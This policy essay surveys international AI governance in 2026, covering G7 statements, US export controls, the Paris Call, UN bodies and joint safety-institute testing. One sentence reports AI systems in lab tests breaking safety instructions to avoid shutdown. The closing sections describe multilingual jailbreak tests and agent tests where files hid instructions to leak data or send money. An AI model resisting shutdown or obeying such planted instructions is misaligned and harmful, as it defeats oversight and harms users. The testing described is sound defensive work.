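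A proposed "trusted partners" scheme would have let approved outsiders use advanced American models despite the restrictions. According to a Reuters report carried by techpartner.news, the partners could have been countries or companies, and they would have used the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Until then the G7 had given developers advice, but this scheme would have given its members something valuable that others lacked. Governments could have attached conditions to it, such as minimum standards for protecting a model from theft.

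On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, allowing it to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to entities named in an annex to his letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he credited the company's engagement with "significant progress" and noted its commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Mayer Brown calls the entities "specific trusted partners", but the Commerce Department authorised them on its own, under US law.

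On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The controls had lasted 18 days. Bove (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that Anthropic had then restored global access to Fable.

Lifting the controls removed the immediate need for a G7 scheme, and the French presidency did not include trusted partners when it listed the channels and initiatives that the group could build on in October. But the underlying problem remained, because the Commerce Department can send another such letter to any developer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

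### The chair's statement of 20 October

The digital ministers met again by video on 20 October, with AI security as one of two subjects. The French chair's statement covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It also covers unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, a danger missing from the May declaration. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release.

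France also came closer than the G7 ever had to saying outright that AI safety is an international problem. The statement describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" because the models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact. The G7 had hardly used this argument in 2023. But according to 春夏冬, the French presidency "recognised" this, and a chair's statement is the chair's own record of a meeting. It is weaker evidence of what Washington accepts than the May declaration, which the ministers issued together.

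The statement calls for G7 members to coordinate how they identify and understand risks and incidents, and how they share information about them. They would do this through existing bodies and voluntary cooperation with developers. They might also add a dedicated high-level group to coordinate during serious, fast-moving incidents.

The case for such a group is fairly strong. Four separate G7 channels share responsibility for the subject: a digital working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and financial regulators, and a diplomatic group on cyber policy. If a frontier model started breaking into banks, all four would have some responsibility for responding, and it isn't clear which would contact the others. But the ministers considered the high-level group only as an option, and three and a half years after Takasaki, the G7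 had still not decided who would coordinate a response.

### The Paris Call

Three weeks later, on 9 November 2026, President Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which had a different membership and was open to both governments and companies. About 50 people joined the discussions, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries as signatories on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and left out one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan. The list then included four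 of the G7's seven members, but not Germany, Italy, the United States or the EU as a body.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign the Call, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The American absence mattered most because the United States has the most frontier developers. It passed up a chance to endorse the sentence about "inherently global" risks, which France had put in the October chair's statement and which the Call repeats almost word for word.

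The developers who signed made four main promises. The one about shutting models down is clearly new, while the 2023 code had already asked for much of the rest:

- They will have ways of shutting down a model's operations within their control, including during training and when only their own staff are using it.
- They will give someone clear responsibility for managing risk, with adequate resources and independent oversight.
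- They will disclose what their models can do, their limits and their known risks.
- They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices.

Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need for clear legal responsibility when a model causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Everyone agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. They also agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

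CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and the text supports that criticism. It sets no deadline, no penalty, and no level of risk at which developers must use the shutdown mechanisms they have promised to build. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so the commitment has no effect where a country has none. The word "verification" appears among the urgent priorities in the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian version.

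The Call also complicates the idea of a group of democracies. Bahrain, a monarchy whose king holds most of the power, signed on the first day, but Germany and Italy did not. France had stayed out of a September appeal by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Governments seem to be choosing their partners separately for each text, which gives them flexibility but makes it hard for a developer to know which promises will last.

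### A binding treaty, with large exemptions

Democracies have also written a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. Canada, Japan and the United States, which are not members, took part in the negotiations. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it when it opened for signature that September, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The whole G7 has now signed, if the EU's signature is counted for France, Germany and Italy.

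The convention is a point in favour of starting with democracies. It would oblige states to make sure AI systems respect human rights and don't undermine democratic institutions. States would have to assess risks, provide remedies for people whose rights a system has violated, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. They would report regularly to a conference of the parties.

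For frontier AI, though, the exemptions remove a good deal:

- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
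- For private companies, a state can choose between applying the treaty's main obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose.

Suppose a company is training a model with dangerous cyber abilities and has not released it. The research exemption probably covers most of this work, and the defence exemption covers the rest if the company is working for an army. The Paris Call deals directly with training and internal use, but compliance is voluntary. The two texts show how hard these governments find it to write rules for frontier models that are both binding and specific.

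Signing the convention also creates few duties. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it then binds only those that have ratified. Whether the US will ratify is especially uncertain, since the administration that signed left office four months later.

### Without China

Critics of the democracies-first view object that it leaves out China, the only country besides the United States that is close to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that Raschka measured at 93 days behind an American one, is free for anyone to download. Even if G7 governments agreed on perfect tests for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a criminal in Lyon could still run Kimi on rented computers.

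Exclusion might also encourage a rival system. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) concluded from that summer's meetings that China aims to build alternative institutions for AI governance. If it succeeds, countries that use both American and Chinese models could face two sets of standards. The G7 has made a rival system a little more likely by presenting its work as proof of what democracies can do. Chinese officials might reject a red-teaming method from a group that advertises its values, even if they would accept the same method from a standards body.

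Defenders can reply that the most capable models are still American, so new dangers should usually appear in those models first. A lead of about three months gives G7 governments a chance to find a problem, warn the operators of hospitals and power stations, and repair some of the software before an equivalent Chinese model is free to download. That lead is useful and is a reason to share information quickly, but it does not stop the Chinese model from being released.

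They can also point to market access. If the Friends Group's 70 members all required the same safety evidence from any company selling them AI services, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to supply it. But the members have made no such agreement, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them privately without dealing with a seller.

How much China's absence matters therefore depends on what the group is trying to do. Democracies can agree on a format for incident reports without China, and China could adopt it later, much as the G20 took up the OECD's principles. Limiting how capable a model may become would be much harder, because their companies would lose ground to a competitor three months behind.

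### Depending on one member

The June order exposed a different weakness in the G7, and a more embarrassing one for most members. Six of the seven rely heavily on American models. When the US government restricted Fable and Mythos, it also cut off the allies with whom it had discussed trustworthy AI for three years. Axios reported that losing the models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The other members are in a poor position to hold the US government or its companies to any commitment while that government controls the supply of models.

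One answer is that American companies also depend on the allies. They need European, Japanese and Canadian customers, and the chips they train on are made with allied equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. So the allies have something to bargain with, but there is little sign that they used it in June. In his letter of 26 June Lutnick pointed to Anthropic's cooperation with the US government, which suggests that the company's commitments did more to ease the controls than anything the leaders said at Evian.

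Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several European and Canadian institutions had proposed a more ambitious answer the year before. Their *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Paris Peace Forum (2025), calls on countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent to protect their sovereignty, security and competitiveness. A jointly built model would give them a fallback if the US government cut off access again, and they could write its safety rules themselves. But it would be expensive, the partners would start well behind companies that improve their models every few months, and success would add another frontier developer to oversee.

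A more modest defence of the G7 is that the allies' dependence on American models makes the forum more necessary. They were going to depend on those models with or without it, and Evian at least let them object in person and propose an alternative within days. I find this the most convincing reply, though it justifies much less than the original argument did. It supports using the G7 to manage relations with Washington, but gives little reason to think the G7 can oversee frontier AI. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027, so the country that declined to sign the Paris Call will have the largest say in whether the high-level group ever meets.

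## The case for including every country

Most of the 69 countries in the G7's Friends Group did not help write the Hiroshima texts they support, and more than 100 other countries have not joined the group. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants every country to help set rules for advanced AI, as do China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. They argue that people exposed to the risks should have a say in how the world handles them, and that rules covering only some countries won't work. They often don't distinguish between these two arguments.

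### Consent

The argument from legitimacy is that countries exposed to AI's risks should have a say in decisions about it. In a speech in Geneva in July 2026, published by the United Nations as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". He said most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures.

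In November, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier lab should bear the cost when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government needs a "kill switch" to shut the lab's models out of the country in a crisis, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). On its own, Barbados has little hope of enforcing either demand against a company in California.

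This argument holds even if wider participation doesn't make AI safer. If the United States and China could remove every danger from AI on their own, Barbados could still fairly object that nobody had consulted it.

The argument is less clear about whether a say means a seat in the discussion, a vote on the rules, or a right to refuse a product. The frontier countries would give up almost nothing by granting every country a seat, while a veto would let any one government block all the others. UN voting is also a rough measure of consent. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same vote as India, and many governments that would vote on AI rules did not win a free election.

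### Coverage

The argument from effectiveness has two parts. The first is that countries resist rules they did not help to write. Cybercrime law provides some evidence for this. The Council of Europe opened a cybercrime convention for signature in 2001. India stayed out, partly because it had not helped draft it, and Russia campaigned for a UN alternative, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. But about 80 countries have joined the older convention, including many outside Europe, so exclusion from the drafting deterred some governments but not others.

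A gap in one country's rules can also undo the rules everywhere else. Guterres argued in Geneva that safety "travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, and that a patchwork of incompatible rules "protects no one". In September he warned competing countries against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", as Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported. Open-weight models are the clearest case. A developer cannot recall one after publishing it, so if a single country permits a dangerous release, people everywhere can get the model.

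A country that tests models before its hospitals buy them gives its patients some protection, so "protects no one" is too strong. The larger difficulty is that coverage and consent require different members. Closing the gaps requires the countries where somebody could train, host or publish a dangerous model. At present those are mainly the United States and China, followed by a few places with large data centres. Barbados's signature would add very little coverage. A treaty with 192 members but without the United States would leave out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and so would cover less of the frontier than a G7 agreement.

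More countries will probably matter for coverage as computing gets cheaper. Even so, the argument from effectiveness supports including every country with serious computing power, while the case for including all 193 UN members rests only on legitimacy.

### What the General Assembly has set up

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States drafted it, more than 120 other countries backed it, and it passed without a vote, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. It promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that also helps development. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, again without a vote. Resolutions like these show what governments are willing to endorse in public, but they don't legally bind countries or companies.

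Guterres had meanwhile appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which produced the best-known figures on exclusion. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, examined seven prominent international AI initiatives. By the UN's publicised count, only seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none.

A breakdown on slides hosted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, confirms that the seven countries are the members of the G7. That half of the finding is partly an artefact, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7's own ministers, which no other country could have joined. The Advisory Body also gave countries no credit for initiatives they had joined only through the EU or the African Union. The figure of 118 is more telling, because the countries left out include nine of the top 60 AI nations.

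The Advisory Body could only advise, but governments took up two of its ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement adopted in September 2024. They promised to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on governing AI. They did not agree on the terms until 26 August 2025, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets them out.

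The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No country may have more than two, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research and publish an annual report, with shorter briefs in between. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the terms do not entitle them to examine a company's models.

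The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments talk with companies, researchers and campaigners. It cannot adopt rules. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

The United States objected even to this, calling both bodies an overreach of the UN's mandate, and demanded a vote on the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay voting against them with the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it suspected the Russian expert of a conflict of interest. More than 70 countries did not vote.

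### The panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Two of its members are American and two are Chinese. They had less than five months before their first report was due. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Much of the safety evidence will be familiar to readers of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads.

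The panel also reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to corporate codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

The panel also described a danger that testers in California or London could easily miss. Tigrinya has between seven and nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In machine translations into Tigrinya, smallpox has become syphilis, and patients have been told that they had received intravenous insecticides when the original text was about antibiotics. This is a safety failure by any ordinary standard, and Tigrinya speakers are the most likely to find it. It is the report's best practical argument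 for wide membership, because including more countries improves the testing itself.

Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, saying that this would politicise the evidence. That probably helps the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree, but a minister who reads the report still doesn't know what the experts would do.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told delegates that 193 nations were taking part, but that was the number invited. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the number above 170. By either count, it was the broadest meeting of governments about AI up to that point. Guterres later remarked that 111 of the countries had never taken part in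 any discussion on AI. He must have meant forums dedicated to AI, since dozens of those countries had backed the 2024 resolutions.

The organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported. Six months of consultations beforehand had drawn more than 1,500 written submissions. Tabassi and colleagues report that in these submissions governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

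The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
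- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

The organisers gave "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" one of the four thematic sessions, but the co-chairs did not include it in their list of four areas of convergence. The list also omits the common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks that Guterres had asked the meeting for. The co-chairs may have judged that governments disagreed too much, or that more of them had talked about development. A developer looking for guidance on testing a frontier model would find more in the G7's 2023 code.

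### China's plan and its new organisation

China supports the UN bodies and is also building its own. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Chinese government published a nonbinding Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 points. Most concern development: computing infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy and help for poorer countries. On safety, China proposed risk testing, shared information about threats and joint emergency responses. The plan treated the UN as the main channel for all this and backed the panel and the Dialogue, which governments were still negotiating.

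At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials contrast it with exclusive clubs and present it as a way to help countries develop their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap". They have tentatively chosen Shanghai for its headquarters.

In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation. Experts at a forum that Tabassi and colleagues held later that month noted that the signatories included no Western countries and few African ones. They saw the organisation as more of "an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Some thought that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. This is plausible, because a ministry can download an open model without its country joining an agreement.

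So far the organisation has fewer than half as many members as the G7's Friends Group, and it hardly looks like a universal alternative. It may matter mainly as a fallback for Beijing if the UN bodies stall. China has good reasons to prefer the UN, where the Group of 77 often takes its side and the United States has lately voted against AI initiatives. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the Chinese delegate asked the experts to make capacity-building a "core issue".

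Some Chinese researchers want a more specific safety agenda than that. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for countries to coordinate their model evaluations, check whether developers keep their safety commitments, and report incidents to one another. These proposals are close to what Guterres wants, and they suggest that Chinese experts, if not yet their government, would have something to negotiate in a universal forum.

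### The call from Bridgetown

At the 2026 UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He wanted shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply these. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged governments to finish it within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

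Most of this is exchanging information and agreeing common standards. Independent oversight could go much further, depending on whether it means a committee that reads companies' reports or inspectors who can enter a lab. Guterres did not say which he meant. The next day, at the Security Council, he asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons but used the looser word "framework" for frontier models, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) shows.

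The responses were friendly but varied. Emmanuel Macron, in a video message, promoted the Paris Call instead, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles before entering a market. Brad Smith of Microsoft agreed that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but also wanted it to spread more quickly in the global South.

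Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway had issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and that Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, was pleased that the summit had heeded it. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors to give every country a basic amount of computing power. The summit's Call to Action had AI safety in its title, but it urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

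Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

### Weak texts and wide agendas

Critics of the universal approach expect any text that some 190 governments can agree on to be weak, and the record so far mostly supports them. Governments ruled out policy advice and military questions so that the UN's scientific panel could be approved without a vote. Guterres told the Security Council that linking AI to the command of nuclear weapons would be a recipe for catastrophe, but the panel is not allowed to study the subject.

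The Assembly can act without consensus by voting, as it did on the panel's members. But a majority can only create a body and choose who sits on it, and can't make an American company hand over a model for testing.

Small groups have also produced weak texts. The G7's code has no penalties and the Paris Call has no deadlines, so the number of members can't fully explain why a text is weak. Time is a better measure of the drawback of including every country. The G7 finished its framework in seven months. Governments at the UN needed more than 21 months to get from the Compact to the first Dialogue, even though they only had to agree on how to hold a discussion.

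The second criticism is that agendas drift from safety to development and access. This has clearly happened, and developing countries openly want it. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by an organisation of developing countries, asks for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress.

Defenders reply that capacity is part of safety, because a health ministry that cannot test a chatbot in Tigrinya cannot tell whether it is dangerous. They can also argue that governments have little reason to accept limits on AI if they are offered nothing in return, and point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which supports access to peaceful nuclear technology for countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

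These replies are good up to a point. Regional pools of processors would help countries adapt models and test them in their own languages, but would not help anyone find out whether the next frontier model can break into a bank's computer systems. Access and safety also compete for time at a two-day annual meeting, and the G7's drift towards adoption suggests that governments tend to favour access when they set the agenda.

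The third problem is a lack of expertise. Few UN members could judge whether a proposed test for dangerous cyber abilities is any good, and the gaps go beyond testing. Of the 24 countries Qiao and colleagues examined, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Civil aviation shows that a universal body can leave technical decisions to the members who understand them. Most of the International Civil Aviation Organization's 193 members build no airliners, and its safety standards come from an elected council of about a fifth of them, which must include the countries most important to air transport. The comparison is limited because the United States wanted common rules for aviation and hosted the 1944 conference that created the organisation, but its government has opposed the UN's work on AI.

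### Science from the UN, rules from smaller groups

A more modest version of the universal view would have the UN supply shared evidence and a place where every country can speak, while smaller groups with the necessary expertise write the rules. The panel leaned this way when it described a UN platform as "one promising option" that would complement existing summits, standards bodies and testing networks. A speaker at the forum held by Tabassi and colleagues compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions without creating new frameworks.

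If a few governments' testing institutes developed a method for measuring whether a model can attack hospital computers, the panel could review the evidence that the method works. At the next Dialogue, countries that buy such models could point out what the method misses, such as attacks in languages nobody had tried. Other governments could then require the test in their own contracts, and 193 countries would never have to negotiate a technical text.

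This would be faster than a universal agreement and would make good use of what the UN has already built. It only partly answers the legitimacy argument, because Barbados would still be commenting on rules that others had drafted. Mottley's demand for a kill switch as a condition of sale would partly address this, since a small country could refuse a product without having to win a vote. But it wouldn't help against an attack by a model that nobody in Barbados had bought.

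Governments will have to choose between these roles in 2027. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May, and its co-chairs must hold consultations to agree "common understandings" on priorities, a requirement the Geneva meeting did not have. In the session that opens in September, the Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Guterres's one-year deadline falls in the same session.

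## The case for cooperating on science and testing first

Governments have found it easier to agree on studying AI than on restricting it. UN members accepted a scientific panel once its terms ruled out policy advice, and G7 ministers have promised to discuss making their risk assessments comparable. Some researchers and officials think international cooperation should start with this kind of work. They argue that governments can agree on facts and test methods even if they can't agree on rules, and that any later rules will need both.

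Suppose the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan agree to forbid the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. They would need a way to measure that help and a score that counts as substantial. If a model passed the American test and failed the British one, the same agreement would allow its release in the United States and forbid it in the United Kingdom. A shared test would be useful even without the ban, because each government could use it to make its own decisions.

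Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that both sides gained from preventing an accident, and that the early designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

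### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The United Kingdom held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China signed its declaration, along with 26 other countries and the EU. In a passage that Bucknall and colleagues quote, the signatories called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and "best addressed through international cooperation". This statement is plainer than anything in the code the G7 had issued two days earlier. The signatories singled out dangers from frontier AI, including misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. They asked for a scientific report to inform their decisions but set no limits on developers or on themselves.

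At a summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity. China took part but did not sign. Bucknall and colleagues class the statement as coordination, in which governments declare a common aim and then pursue it separately. More practically, 16 companies at the summit promised to publish safety frameworks, and a smaller group of governments agreed to connect their new testing institutes.

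France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes this in *France’s AI Action Summit* as a move away from an exclusive focus on safety and towards adoption. More than 60 governments, including China and the EU, signed the closing statement, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025).

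The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign for partly different reasons. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes the US vice-president telling delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the British government cited national security and "global governance". John Tasioulas, a philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, thought the United Kingdom was also aligning itself with Washington and preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. The declaration was mostly about sustainability, inclusion, human rights and the future of work, so refusing to sign it is weak evidence that either government objected to cooperating on safety tests.

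Both came back a year later, when India held its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The list of endorsements published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Early press reports gave lower totals, probably because governments kept joining after the summit closed.

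The New Delhi declaration required little of its signatories. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety". Its passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

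Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading it with a federal budget of nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) lists the participation of developing countries and closer ties between rule-making and science among the Swiss priorities.

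### Why safety lost prominence

The change of government in Washington can't fully explain the shift, because France had chosen "action" as its theme while Joe Biden was still president. Wider participation also mattered. Twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley Park and 90 in New Delhi, and most of the newcomers have no frontier developer and want better access to the technology. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report that safety in the global South is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The G7 and the UN have moved in the same direction.

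The word "safety" became a liability. Days after the Paris summit, the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* describes as a sharper focus on national security. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to test models for national-security dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

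The institutes can keep testing under a new name. Weapons and cyberattacks were always among the main reasons for having them, and "security" covers both. The wider American mandate is more of a problem. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST, which houses the American institute, also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations. The consortium's work now includes promoting American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). A foreign regulator deciding whether to rely on American test results may wonder whether the testers are also promoting the products they test.

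### A network of testers

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

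Early in 2026, the members set out their points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that testers should decide what they want to find out before they begin, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, check their results for errors and state how uncertain those results are. Testers should also consider how a model behaves in different languages. The members had not settled how much detail to publish, what to test first when money is short, or how to test a whole system rather than only the model inside it.

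These points are elementary, but two governments can't compare test results without them, and the United States agreed to them a year after refusing to sign in Paris. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's first guidance for independent testers, completed in mid-2026. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, how to keep settings comparable, and how to bring out a model's full ability, which testers call elicitation.

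### What the joint tests found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial run on one model before the members' first meeting. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents that test as a proof of concept.

In the second, published in February 2025, the institutes tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, work outside English. The test covered ten languages. The institutes started with English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, plus jailbreak attempts, and translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own software, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People from the institutes then graded the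 answers in languages they knew, and their grades overrode the third model's.

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, but do not say which model got which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, even in widely spoken ones such as Mandarin. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. The judge model's ratings differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. It often wrongly accepted answers that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful information.

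The Canadian graders ran into a different problem. One prompt meant to test for a copyright violation concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the request was legal in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. Translating a test is not enough if the right answer depends on the country.

The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file browser. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity part, which the EU's AI Office helped to run, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

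To check for fraud and leaks, the testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something plainly criminal, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the model had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The larger model passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between about 14% and 35% (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

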